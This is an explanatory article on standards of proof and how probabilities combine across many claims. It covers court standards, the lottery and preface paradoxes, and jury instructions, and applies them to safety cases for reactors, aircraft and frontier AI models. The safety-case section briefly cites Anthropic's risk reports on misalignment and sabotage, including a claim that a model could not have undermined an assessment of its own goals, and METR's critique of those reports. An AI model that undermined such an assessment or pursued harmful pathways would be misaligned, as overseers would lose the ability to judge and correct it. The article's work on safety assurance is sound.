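# Standards of Proof for Conjunctions of Claims, and Probability Thresholds for Safety Cases

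## Standards of proof, probability and safety cases

A standard of proof sets how much support a claim needs before someone accepts it and acts on it. The best-known standards are those of the courts, where a plaintiff, the party who brings a civil lawsuit, usually wins by showing that the claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Engineers and regulators make the same kind of decision when they judge whether a reactor or an aircraft is safe enough to operate, and AI developers now make it before they release a new model.

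Most claims of this sort have several parts, which lawyers call elements. For example, a tenant who falls on a staircase and sues the landlord has to prove that the light was out, that the landlord knew it, and that the darkness caused the fall. If the evidence makes each element 0.6 probable, each is more likely true than not, but their conjunction, the claim that all three are true, may still be more likely false than true. Should the tenant win? Legal scholars, philosophers and engineers have proposed incompatible rules for such cases, and comparing the rules takes a little probability theory.

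### Probability and odds

In work on legal proof, a probability is usually a degree of belief that fits the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains that a past event either happened or did not, so its objective chance is now 1 or 0, but a person with incomplete evidence can still reasonably believe in it to degree 0.6. Critics call such numbers arbitrary. Defenders reply that a degree of belief should reflect a conscientious reading of the evidence, including any available frequencies, and that an assessor who cannot honestly name one figure can give a range.

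The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A on the supposition that B is true. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). Direction matters: if a die shows an even number, the probability that it shows a two is 1/3, whereas if it shows a two, the probability that the number is even is 1. Rearranging the definition gives the chain rule for a conjunction:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

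To find the probability that several claims are all true, an assessor multiplies together the probability of each claim given the ones before it. Two claims are independent when learning that one is true doesn't change the probability of the other. The assessor can use unconditional probabilities only when the claims are independent. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities of the tenant's three elements gives 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216.

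Experts in criminal trials have multiplied probabilities without checking for independence. At the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles, the prosecutor had a mathematician assume frequencies for six features of the robbers, including a beard (1 in 10), a mustache (1 in 4) and a yellow convertible (1 in 10). Their product was 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted. California's Supreme Court reversed the verdict in 1968, partly because men with beards often have mustaches. In England, a pediatrician testified against Sally Clark, whose two infant sons had died. He squared the 1-in-8,543 chance of one sudden infant death to get 1 in 73 million for two, although genes or surroundings that endanger one child in a family may also endanger the next. An appeal court eventually overturned her conviction.

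A probability can also be written as odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1, and 0.9 is 9 to 1. Odds make differences near certainty easier to see. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the odds by more than five, from 19 to 1 up to 99 to 1.

### The legal standards and their figures

American courts work with three main standards. Clermont, in *Procedure's Magical Number Three*, points out that in theory there could have been a continuum.

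The ordinary civil standard of proof is preponderance of the evidence, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, explains it as "more likely than not". Justice Kavanaugh's opinion in the US Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) says it is the default because it lets the two sides share the risk of error about equally. In that case, a food distributor had to prove that its sales staff fell outside the overtime rules. Lower courts had required clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, and the justices unanimously held that this was wrong. The stricter standard applies where a statute or the Constitution requires it, and in a few unusual cases where the government acts coercively against an individual, such as by confining someone to a psychiatric hospital, ending a parent's rights or taking away citizenship.

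Criminal cases require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The difference between this standard and the civil one can decide a case. A jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995, but the victim's family later won a civil suit against him over the same killing.

Legal probabilists, who analyze trials with probability theory, have assigned figures to all three standards. The table compares the figures that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports with the average answers of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, surveyed for *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016).

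| Standard | Usual figure | As odds | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | above 0.5 | better than 1 to 1 | 54.4% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | about 0.75 to 0.8 | 3 to 1 up to 4 to 1 | 73.4% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | above 0.95 | better than 19 to 1 | 90.1% |

The judges were a convenience sample of people attending training conferences, but their average for reasonable doubt agrees with older work. McCauliff put similar questions to federal judges for a 1982 article and got an average of 90.3 percent. Individual judges can differ widely, though. In a survey from around 1970, about a third of the judges equated proof beyond reasonable doubt with 100 percent certainty and another third with 80 percent.

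Few courts will put a number on reasonable doubt. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) collects many American rulings that discourage or bar trial judges from defining the phrase at all, let alone in numbers. One federal appeals court reasoned in 1988 that jurors already know what "reasonable" and "doubt" mean. In another case that year, Judge Richard Posner wrote that numerical probabilities help investors and gamblers but would probably not help a jury. Judge Jack Weinstein, however, discussed figures of 95 and 99 percent in *United States v. Fatico* (1978) and polled the judges of his own district, whose answers ranged from 76 to 95 percent. Avoiding numbers has a drawback, because numbers change verdicts. In mock trials with students, rewording the legal definition made no difference, but replacing it with 51, 71 or 91 percent produced more acquittals at the higher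 figures.

English judges tell juries that they must be "sure" of guilt. *The Crown Court Compendium and the criminal standard of proof* (McKeown, 2022) describes the official guidance, which advises judges against elaborating. The model direction in the guidance's December 2025 edition still contains no figure. People interpret the word differently. When the legal scholar Michael Zander asked members of the public what probability would make them sure, three quarters said at least 90 percent, but one in twenty said under 70. *Are you sure?* (McKeown, Keane and Stares, 2026) reports a newer survey that found a serious risk of jurors setting the standard too high by taking "sure" to mean absolutely certain.

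An absolute threshold is a fixed probability, such as 0.5 or 0.95, that a claim must exceed to be accepted. A threshold of 0.5 is close to how judges describe the civil standard, and some have put the minimum at 50.1 percent. The 0.95 figure is a theorist's reconstruction of reasonable doubt, and another theorist could defend 0.9 or 0.99.

### How a safety case is built

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) follows British defense practice in defining a safety case as an organized argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The burden of proof is on the developer, and a reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt the older approach, in which manufacturers followed set design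 rules and nobody had to show that the result was safe. The nuclear, aviation, petrochemical, rail and defense industries use safety cases, and so do makers of autonomous vehicles. Practitioners mostly think they work, but there is little empirical evidence either way, and critics warn that a weak case can create false assurance.

The argument is structured as a tree. The main claim is at the top, for instance that an aircraft's control software is safe to fly. Subclaims support it, and these may have subclaims of their own. The lowest claims rest on evidence, such as test results, analyses and inspection records. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example that starts with a record of software tests. The record supports a claim about what the engineers measured, namely that the tests exercised a specified proportion of the program's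 structure. That claim supports a more useful one, that the program contains no unreachable code, such as disabled debugging routines that a fault might reactivate in flight.

That second step holds only if the engineers measured coverage on the code the machine executes, not on the source text that programmers write. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a condition a sideclaim. Logically it is one more premise, and a case could list it among the subclaims. They keep it separate because the remaining doubt is often about whether such conditions hold, for example whether a model is faithful, a tool works, or a list of hazards is complete.

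Developers of AI systems have begun to write arguments in this style. Buhl and colleagues sketch an "inability" case, whose top claim is that a model poses no unacceptable risk because it lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The subclaims are that the model stays below particular danger levels, and the evidence comes from capability tests and outside experts. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 lists numbered claims with evidence under each. One claim concerns an assessment of whether the model has dangerous goals, and the next is a side condition stated as a separate claim, that the model could not have undermined that assessment. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's researchers describe arguing separately, over a couple of pages each, that the risk was low along nine pathways to harm. Arguing from a list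 of pathways adds the side condition that the list omits nothing important. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an analysis of a later Anthropic report, therefore puts harm by an unlisted pathway in a separate category.

### A probability inside a claim and confidence in the claim

The claim "this system fails less than once in 100,000 uses" contains a probability, but the claim as a whole is either true or false. An assessor who has read the evidence will also assign a probability to the claim being true, say 0.95. This probability is the assessor's confidence, and doubt is one minus confidence, here 0.05. Bloomfield and Rushby call work on the probability within the claim internal assessment, and work on confidence in the claim external assessment. The top claim in some nuclear safety cases states a probability of failure. In many other safety cases, the top claim is that the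 system is correct, so the only probability to assess is confidence in that claim.

The same evidence supports different degrees of confidence in different claims. Suppose a system completes 300,000 independent test uses without a failure, and the assessor initially treated every possible failure rate as equally likely. The assessor's confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 should be about 0.95, but confidence that it is below 1 in a million should be only about 0.26. A developer can therefore nearly always raise confidence by making a weaker claim, and a requirement that sets only the failure rate or only the confidence level lets the developer relax the other.

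Confusing confidence in a claim with the failure probability it states can also hide most of the risk. Suppose confidence in the 1-in-100,000 claim is 0.95, and that if the claim is false, it is because the tests missed the conditions of real service and the system fails once in 100 uses. The probability of failure on the next use is then at most 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or roughly 1 in 2,000. This is about fifty times the claimed probability, and nearly all of it comes from the 0.05 probability that the claim is false.

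The English Court of Appeal dealt with a version of this confusion in *R v Broughton* (2020). A jury had convicted a man of manslaughter for failing to get help for his girlfriend, who died after taking drugs he supplied. A medical expert put her chance of survival with prompt treatment at 90 percent. *Causation in homicide* (Rasiah, 2024) recounts that the court quashed the conviction because this evidence did not prove that his negligence was a significant cause of her death. In a passage quoted in *Causation in Gross Negligence Manslaughter* (Hancox), the judges compared the case to an operation with a 10 percent risk of death, where doctor and patient could both call the chances very good, "but none could be sure". Even a juror who was certain that her chance was 90 percent could, on that evidence alone, be no more than 90 percent confident that treatment would have saved her. The court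 meant to keep percentages out of the standard of proof, but 2 Hare Court (2020), a London barristers' chambers, noted that lawyers might now cite the ruling as proof that there is a percentage below which no jury can be sure.

Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case for an AI system covers both the probability of harm and the developer's confidence in the case. Its objective is a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people, and the developer separately explains how confident it is in each claim and in the whole case. Published cases have been vaguer. In February 2026, Anthropic described the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development as "very low" rather than giving a figure. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, replied in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*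 (2026) that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. This objection concerns confidence in the claim, so it would apply whatever probability "very low" meant.

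## Why a fixed threshold fails for conjunctions

An assessor can find that every claim in a safety case meets the same probability threshold and still have good reason to expect that at least one is false. If n claims are independent and each has probability p, the probability that all of them are true is p to the power n. With twenty such claims at 0.95 each, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the assessor should be only about 36 percent confident that all twenty are true.

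If the threshold is 0.95, two independent claims with a probability of 0.95 each pass, but their conjunction, at about 0.90, fails. With fourteen such claims, the conjunction is more likely false than true. Raising the threshold to 0.99 only increases the number of claims needed for this to happen, to 69.

For a conjunction of n independent claims to have a probability of 0.95, each claim needs a probability equal to the nth root of 0.95. For twenty claims this is about 0.9974, so the allowed chance that each claim is false falls from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 390.

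| Number of independent claims | Conjunction if each claim is at 0.95 | Probability each claim needs for a conjunction at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.9747 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.9898 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.9949 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.9974 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.9995 |

### When the claims depend on each other

Claims about a single system are rarely independent. Suppose each of twenty claims says that one bolt in a bridge will hold, and all the bolts come from the same batch of steel. The batch is good with probability 0.96, and if it is bad, every bolt fails. If the batch is good, each bolt independently holds with probability 0.9896. Each claim then still has a probability of 0.95, but the probability that all twenty bolts hold is 0.96 × 0.9896²⁰, or about 0.78. Because of the shared cause, failures tend to occur together, so the probability that no bolt fails is higher than it would be if the claims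 were independent.

Dependence can also make a conjunction less probable. If exactly one of twenty closed boxes contains a prize, the claim "this box is empty" has a probability of 0.95 for each box. The conjunction of all twenty claims has a probability of 0, because one of the boxes contains the prize.

An assessor who knows nothing about the dependence can still work out limits. A conjunction cannot be more probable than its least probable part, because the part is true whenever the conjunction is. The lower limit comes from a rule for two claims:

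P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B)

Since P(A or B) is at most 1, P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. Repeating this step for each further claim gives a lower limit for n claims with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

P(all n claims) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)

If the right-hand side is negative, the lower limit is 0. Three claims at 0.6 give 1.8 − 2, which is negative, so their conjunction can have any probability from 0 to 0.6. It is 0.6 if the three claims are true in exactly the same situations. It can be 0 if, for example, there are ten equally probable situations and claim A is false in situations 1 to 4, B is false in 5 to 8, and C is false in 9, 10, 1 and 2. Each claim is then true in six of the ten situations, but at least one claim is false in every situation.

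Knowing how the claims are related narrows the range of possible probabilities for their conjunction. In the tenant's lawsuit, the darkness cannot have caused the fall unless the light was out. If both elements have a probability of 0.6, they must be true together or false together, and the probability of all three elements being true cannot fall below 0.2.

The lower limit is easier to use when the assessor writes it in terms of doubt. If each probability pᵢ is 1 − dᵢ, where dᵢ is the doubt in that claim, the limit becomes 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ). The doubt in a conjunction is therefore at most the sum of the doubts in its parts, however the claims depend on each other. The sum can overstate the doubt because it counts twice any situation in which two claims are both false. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, gives the exact doubt for two claims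 as the sum of their doubts minus the probability that both are false. He traces the idea to George Boole in 1854.

For twenty claims at 0.95, the doubts add up to 1, so the bound guarantees only that the conjunction's probability is at least 0. The bound is much more useful when the doubts are small. Guaranteeing a conjunction at 0.95 with no assumption about dependence requires a probability of 0.9975 for each of the twenty claims, barely more than the 0.9974 required if they are independent. An assessor who can get the individual doubts that low therefore has little need to assume independence.

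### The lottery paradox

None of this arithmetic is in dispute. The dispute is about what a person should accept, given the arithmetic, and it arises because three attractive principles conflict:

- **Threshold rule:** accept any claim whose probability is above a fixed threshold, which is less than 1.
- **Conjunction closure:** if you accept each of several claims, accept their conjunction.
- **Consistency:** never accept a contradiction.

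In 1961, the philosopher Henry Kyburg published the proof that nobody can follow all three. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and a fair lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner. The claim "ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 0.99, so the threshold rule says to accept it. The same goes for every other ticket. By conjunction closure, a person who accepts these hundred claims must also accept that every ticket will lose. But one ticket is certain to win, so the person accepts that too. By closure again, the person must accept that every ticket will lose and one ticket will win, which is a contradiction.

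Raising the threshold does not help, because a larger lottery recreates the paradox. For a threshold t, any lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets is large enough, so 21 tickets suffice for a threshold of 0.95 and 101 for 0.99. *A Review of the Lottery Paradox* (Wheeler, 2007) uses 1,000 tickets and a threshold of 0.99. Kyburg used a million tickets in a 1970 version that Makinson quotes.

### The preface paradox

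In 1964 David Makinson, a graduate student who had not heard of Kyburg's work, read the preface to a mathematics textbook by R. L. Wilder. Wilder thanked his colleagues and added that they were not to blame for the errors to be found in the book. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson 1965) drew a problem about rational belief from this remark. An author believes each statement in a new book, having checked it. But readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that at least one statement in the new book is false. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

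The two paradoxes differ in ways that matter for the proposed solutions. The lottery paradox involves exact odds and the same evidence about each ticket, while in the preface paradox an author has separate evidence for each statement and need not assign it a probability. The statements in the book could all be true, but the rules of the lottery don't allow every ticket to lose. The author's beliefs are also inconsistent before the author applies conjunction closure, because the belief expressed in the preface denies the conjunction of the others.

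An author who is 99.9 percent confident of each of 3,000 independent statements should be about 95 percent confident that at least one is wrong, so it is reasonable for the preface to admit error. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had written in a 1929 manuscript that people can be nearly certain of each of many claims and also nearly certain that one of them is false.

In 1965 Makinson tentatively suggested that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set as a whole is not. He admitted the unwelcome consequence that an author who wants a rational set of beliefs must change some of them, even though there is nothing wrong with any one. By 2012 he had become more tolerant of the inconsistency. Dropping the belief that errors remain would ignore experience, and cutting every statement that carries any risk would leave a very slim book. He thinks the sensible course is to recheck everything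 for as long as the effort is bearable, and then to accept any inconsistency that remains. He considers this reasonable when there are many claims and removing the inconsistency would take a lot of work, but a person whose dozen beliefs contradict each other should revise them.

### Demanding certainty or restricting the threshold rule

One way to avoid the lottery paradox is to accept only claims that are certain. If every accepted claim has a doubt of 0, the doubts sum to 0 however many claims there are, so conjunction closure always holds. This seems natural enough for the lottery, since a person can wait for the draw.

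Kyburg objected that a rule this strict would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world. *The Psychological Dimension of the Lottery Paradox* (Nagel 2018) quotes him pointing out that any statistical hypothesis "of the sort that everyone simply accepts" also has some chance of being false. His favorite example of something highly probable but uncertain was that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule would be equally unworkable in engineering, where no finite number of successful tests removes all doubt. Even waiting for the draw before forming a belief can do harm. Makinson imagines a man who watches a friend spend extravagantly on lottery tickets and says nothing, because he refuses to believe that the tickets will lose.

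Supporters of a more moderate proposal keep ordinary beliefs but deny that high probability alone is enough for acceptance. They start from intuitions about lotteries. The philosopher Julia Staffel asks why anyone would buy or keep a ticket if they could rationally believe it will lose. Not everyone shares these intuitions. Nagel reports a 2014 survey by John Turri and Ori Friedman in which about 80 percent of participants said that a person thinking of buying a ticket was justified in believing it would lose, though about 90 percent said the person did not *know* this. Nagel warns that some participants may have taken "justified" to mean that the belief was useful, so the survey is not conclusive.

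Even if the intuition is right, a ban on accepting claims based on odds alone would not solve the preface paradox. The book's author has looked up dates, read documents and checked calculations, so it is hard to name a kind of evidence the author lacks for any single statement.

Other philosophers have tried to repair the threshold rule with a formal exception. Under one version, a person may accept any highly probable claim unless it belongs to a group of highly probable claims that cannot all be true. The exception blocks "ticket 1 will lose", as intended, but it also blocks nearly every other claim. Suppose the probability that a bridge is sound is 0.99, and a lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. For each ticket, the claim "either the bridge is unsound or this ticket will lose" has a probability of at least 0.999. If all these claims are true and the bridge is sound, every ticket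 loses, which is impossible. The claim that the bridge is sound therefore belongs to a group of highly probable claims that cannot all be true, so the exception rules it out.

Douven and Williamson (2006), in *Generalizing the lottery paradox*, proved that a broad class of formal solutions to the paradox, on which high probability normally justifies acceptance, reduces to the claim that a probability of 1 is sufficient for acceptance. A repair has to use something beyond the formal features they considered, and philosophers have since designed belief rules that do this and keep closure.

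### Giving up conjunction closure

Kyburg drew a different lesson from his lottery, keeping the threshold rule and abandoning closure. He jokingly called philosophers' insistence on conjoining everything "conjunctivitis". On his view, a person should accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, and also accept that one ticket will win, but not accept that every ticket will lose. This person never accepts a contradiction, because a contradiction has a probability of 0. The accepted claims cannot all be true, but Kyburg thought that this alone does not make any of them irrational to accept.

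Richard Foley defended the same position as part of a theory of belief. In 1992 he named the "Lockean thesis", after John Locke. It holds that it is rational to believe a claim exactly when it is rational to have a degree of confidence in it above some threshold. If the threshold is below 1, the thesis is incompatible with conjunction closure. Foley argued that people want their beliefs to be accurate but also to cover a good deal of the world. Someone who refused to hold any set of beliefs that must contain an error would have to give up many well-supported ones.

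We can test this reply with the twenty boxes. Suppose a player is asked whether each box is empty, and gains a point for each right answer, loses a point for each wrong one and gets nothing for a box left unanswered. A player who says "empty" for all twenty is certain to make one mistake and scores 18. Leaving one box unanswered means a mistake is no longer certain, but lowers the expected score to 17.1. Guessing which box holds the prize and calling the rest empty lowers it to 16.2. In this game, the player does best by giving a set of answers they know contains an error.

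David Christensen added a case against closure in his 2004 book *Putting Logic in its Place*, and Talbott (2005) retells it in a review of the same title. Professor X is a historian who believes that every earlier book in the field contains errors, that colleagues Y and Z are more careful scholars, and that even their new books will turn out to contain mistakes. X has also just published a book and believes every statement in it. If X follows conjunction closure, X must believe that this book, unlike all the others, is free of error. To illustrate what he calls the "ripples of intuitive irrationality" from this belief, Christensen imagines a large cash prize for any history book in which nobody finds an error within a year. X would have to expect to win the prize, and might turn down a good deal on a used car, thinking a much better one will soon be affordable.

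Christensen instead applies logic to degrees of confidence. If one claim logically implies another, a person should be at least as confident of the second as of the first. So when several premises together imply a conclusion, the person should be at least as confident of the conclusion as of the conjunction of the premises, and may be more confident if there are other grounds for it. The laws of probability then constrain beliefs without a separate closure rule.

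Defenders of closure doubt that this is enough. Suppose a critic shows that several statements in an author's book together imply a controversial conclusion. The author may accept the conclusion or take back one of the statements. Dellsén argues in *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance* that it would be outrageous for the author to agree that the statements imply the conclusion but deny being committed to it. Without closure, though, the author seems free to do this.

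Supporters of the Lockean thesis can explain part of what is wrong with the author's answer. If the threshold is 0.9 and three independent statements each pass it, their conjunction has a probability above 0.729. The denial of the conclusion then has a probability below 0.271, so the author cannot rationally believe it. But as Dellsén points out, this explanation weakens as premises are added. With 22 statements, the upper limit on the denial's probability rises to just above 0.9. The author might then rationally believe all 22 and also believe that the conclusion is false, even though an argument does not seem to lose its force when a twenty-second premise is added.

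The Lockean reply also fails to explain why the author should believe the conclusion. Two independent premises, each with a probability of 0.94, pass a threshold of 0.9, but their conjunction has a probability of about 0.88 and fails it. A Lockean can answer that the conclusion should fail, since the evidence for it is weaker. That seems right about how confident the author should be. But it leaves the critic no obvious way to insist that an author who accepts the premises also accept the conclusion, and much of the appeal of closure comes from situations in which people need to do that.

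### What closure is for

People who reason together usually cannot carry a full set of probabilities from one step to the next, so each records a claim as accepted and the next person builds on it. For example, one engineer confirms that a valve closes, another takes this as given when analyzing the cooling system, and a manager signs off the plant based on both reports. Similarly, someone planning a trip who has settled that the train leaves at ten and that the ride to the station takes half an hour combines the two facts without calculating the probability of both. Conjunction closure entitles people to combine claims they accepted separately.

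The philosopher Mark Kaplan has argued that belief works like this too, because a person's beliefs make up a story about the world, and the parts of a story have to fit together. Dellsén finds this persuasive for scientific explanations, which combine theories, background assumptions and initial conditions, and would be useless if scientists weren't allowed to draw conclusions from several parts at once. But he thinks closure applies to acceptance, not to belief as such. Accepting a claim, in his sense, means treating it as given while trying to understand some particular thing. A writer can treat every statement in her book as given when explaining a war, and still believe that the book contains a mistake.

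This distinction explains why closure is useful without leading to the absurd consequences for Professor X. It is less helpful to someone who must decide whether to open a plant. Treating twenty claims as given helps them work out how the plant would behave if all the claims were true, but the people living nearby also face the risk that one is false.

Closure causes trouble over long chains because accepting a claim hides the remaining doubt about it. Makinson describes a "quick and dirty" form of bookkeeping that treats any claim that passes the threshold as certain until someone rejects it. This method was once popular among computer scientists working on automated reasoning. It saves a lot of work but discards the difference between 0.95 and 1 at every step, so a manager who receives twenty accepted claims has no record that their conjunction may have a probability of 0.36. Makinson calls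 it foolhardy to work this way when better information about the probabilities is available.

Dropping closure avoids that error but makes the outcome depend on how people divide up their claims. If a developer's overall claim has a probability of 0.36, it fails a threshold of 0.95. But if the developer splits it into twenty independent parts and submits them one at a time, all twenty may pass. A reviewer who checks only the parts will then approve everything the developer needs without accepting the overall claim.

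A fixed threshold is also awkward when evidence arrives over time, because confirming a claim that a reviewer already accepts can change whether they accept a conjunction. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and a reviewer accepts two independent claims, each with a probability of 0.96. Their conjunction has a probability of about 0.92, so the reviewer doesn't accept it. If a later inspection shows for certain that the first claim is true, the conjunction's probability rises to 0.96 and the reviewer accepts it.

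Makinson proposes a compromise in which people go on using conjunction but keep track of how much probability may be lost. He calls conjunction a "lossy" rule, by analogy with the compression of digital images, where each round may discard some detail. The loss is limited because the doubt in a conjunction is at most the sum of the doubts in its claims. If ten claims each have a doubt of at most 0.001, their conjunction has a doubt of at most 0.01. Some other forms of reasoning have no such limit, such as assuming that a conclusion survives added information. A claim that is 99.9 percent probable on the evidence can drop to 0 when one more fact comes in.

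Makinson advises starting from claims well above the threshold and conjoining them sparingly. Confidence can fall in the same way in any argument that needs several uncertain premises, even if its conclusion is not a conjunction. For example, someone who is 95 percent confident that a pump works, and 95 percent confident that the reactor will stay cool if it does, may be only 90 percent confident on those grounds that the reactor will stay cool.

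This compromise works better when people know the number of claims in advance. If a safety case will contain exactly twenty, a reviewer can require each to reach 0.9975 and then safely conjoin them all. If colleagues can keep adding claims indefinitely, no fixed requirement below 1 is strict enough, because in a long enough list the doubt allowed for each claim adds up to more than the total allowed. The reviewer then has to keep a running total of the doubt as claims are added.

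An assessor who keeps a running total of the doubts in a long argument's premises must also add the doubt that the conclusion follows from them. When Andrew Wiles first presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a colleague found a mistake in it, and Wiles needed another year to produce a new proof. Talbott observes that when Wiles first presented the new proof, it would have been irrational for him to be as confident of the theorem as of its premises. His confidence could reasonably rise as other mathematicians checked the work.

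## Proving each element and proving the whole claim

When a plaintiff must prove several elements, a court has to choose whether to apply the standard of proof to each element or to the whole claim. Suppose a cyclist hit by a van sues a delivery company, and she must prove that the driver was careless and was working for the company. The evidence makes each element 0.7 probable, so each passes the civil threshold of 0.5. If the elements are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, so the claim as a whole falls below the threshold.

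Laurence Tribe, a law professor, pointed out this difficulty in 1971, but the long debate about it began with *The Probable and the Provable*, a 1977 book by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. Cohen thought it unfair to demand that a plaintiff who has proved every element also prove their conjunction. He concluded that courts do not reason with ordinary probability and designed an alternative system for them, which he called Baconian. Few legal scholars adopted it. *Burdens of Persuasion in Civil Cases* (Allen and Lively, 2004) objects that errors about single elements add up in Cohen's system just as they do in the ordinary one.

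### The premises that conflict

Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, list the assumptions behind the problem. With one of them split in two, they are:

1. A legal claim is the conjunction of its elements.
2. The jury gives each element a probability between 0 and 1, based on the evidence.
3. The probability of the claim is the product of the probabilities of its elements, using conditional probabilities where the elements depend on each other.
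4. A plaintiff who fails to prove any one element to the required threshold loses.
5. A plaintiff who proves every element to the threshold wins.
6. A plaintiff wins if the probability of the whole claim is above the threshold, and otherwise loses.

The cyclist wins under premise 5 and loses under premise 6, so the two premises conflict. Both are rules that a legal system can adopt or drop, not laws of probability. Premise 4 adds no further conflict. It follows from premises 3 and 6, because a conjunction cannot be more probable than its least probable part.

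Schwartz and Sober drop premise 5, developing a suggestion that the legal scholar Dale Nance made in 1986. On their view, proof of each element is necessary for the plaintiff to win but not sufficient. Jurors can still use the list of elements to check that the plaintiff's story contains everything the law requires, and can reject the claim as soon as one element falls below the threshold. If every element passes, they must then ask whether the whole story is more likely true than not.

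For a claim with four equally probable, independent elements to exceed 0.5, each element needs a probability above 0.84, which makes the plaintiff's task look hard. Schwartz and Sober suspect that many scholars hold on to premise 5 because such figures seem unfair, and they regard this reaction as a mathematical mistake. The number of elements depends partly on drafting. Lawyers sometimes divide negligence into four elements (duty, breach, causation and damages) and sometimes into three or two, but this changes neither what the plaintiff has to show nor how probable the plaintiff's story is.

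Under premise 5, however, redrafting the elements could change the verdict. If the law treated "a company driver carelessly hit the cyclist" as a single element, the cyclist would lose. Similarly, a developer could win approval by submitting a claim in parts.

### How many claims fall between the two tests

Nobody seems to have counted the claims in which each element meets the standard of proof but the whole claim does not. Schwartz and Sober offer no estimate, and they knew of no study showing that juries give verdicts to plaintiffs with such claims. They argue that the two tests differ less than the usual examples suggest, because most elements of a claim make each other more probable. Carelessness makes injury more probable, for instance, and evidence that a robber threatened someone is often also evidence that the robber had a weapon.

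Suppose there is a 0.95 probability that the defendant was at fault, given that the defendant's conduct caused the injury. The probability of both fault and causation then exceeds 0.5 if the probability of causation is above about 0.526. A claim can pass when each element is tested separately but fail when tested as a whole only if the probability of causation is between 0.5 and about 0.526. If the conditional probability were 0.7 instead, that range would extend to about 0.714.

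Sometimes one element logically implies another, which narrows the gap further. A breach of duty implies that there was a duty, and harm caused by a breach implies both the breach and the harm. If jurors understand causation in this full sense, the probability of a negligence claim is the probability of causation, and the two tests agree. In the earlier example of the tenant's fall, the claim that darkness caused the fall implies that the light was out, but not that the landlord knew. If the probability that darkness caused the fall is 0.6, the tenant's whole claim passes only if the probability that the landlord knew, given that darkness caused the fall, is above 0.83.

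Schwartz and Sober mention an exception, the crime of possessing a gun as a convicted felon, where the possession and the earlier conviction appear to be independent. They add that such facts about a person's status are usually easy to prove. One element can also make another less probable, though Schwartz and Sober say little about this. In a fraud case, a blatant lie makes it more probable that the defendant knew the statement was false, but less probable that the plaintiff reasonably believed it.

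Much also depends on how the court words its questions. In some civil trials, the jury returns a special verdict, which is a set of answers to written questions, instead of finding for one side. A California form for negligence cases first asks jurors whether the defendant was negligent. If they answer yes, they then decide whether the negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm. A juror who has just answered yes may judge causation on the assumption that the defendant was negligent. If this juror's probabilities are 0.7 for negligence and 0.7 for causation given negligence, the probability of both is 0.49. Dependence between the elements does not raise this probability any further, because the second figure already takes it into account.

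### What judges tell juries

Whether American law contains premise 5 is partly a question of fact. Schwartz and Sober tried to answer it by surveying pattern jury instructions, the model texts judges use to explain the law to jurors. They collected 47 sets for civil cases and 45 for criminal cases from 55 jurisdictions (states, the District of Columbia and federal circuits).

| What jurors are to do | Civil sets | Criminal sets |
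|---|---|---|
| Find for the claimant if each element is proved | 11 | 15 |
| Apply the standard to the whole claim, and also check each element | 18 | 21 |
| Find for the claimant if "all" the elements are proved, or similar wording | 5 | 4 |
| Require proof of each element, with no order to find for the claimant | 9 | 1 |
| Apply the standard to the whole claim only | 4 | 4 |

Only the sets in the top row clearly contain premise 5. In the District of Columbia, for example, a judge following the model text tells jurors in a negligence case that they must find for a plaintiff who proves each of three elements. Virginia judges tell jurors that they "shall" convict if the prosecution has proved each element beyond a reasonable doubt.

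Schwartz and Sober conclude that most jurisdictions avoid the conflict, but for civil cases this depends on how they classified the third and fourth rows. "All the elements" could mean all of them together or each one separately, and a judge who only lists what the plaintiff must prove has not told jurors whether proving it is enough. If we count the 14 civil sets in those rows with the top row, 25 of the 47 civil sets contain premise 5. The same change would raise the criminal total only to 20 of 45. Special verdict forms add to the uncertainty, because jurors who answer yes to every question usually cannot find for the defendant, except perhaps by awarding no money.

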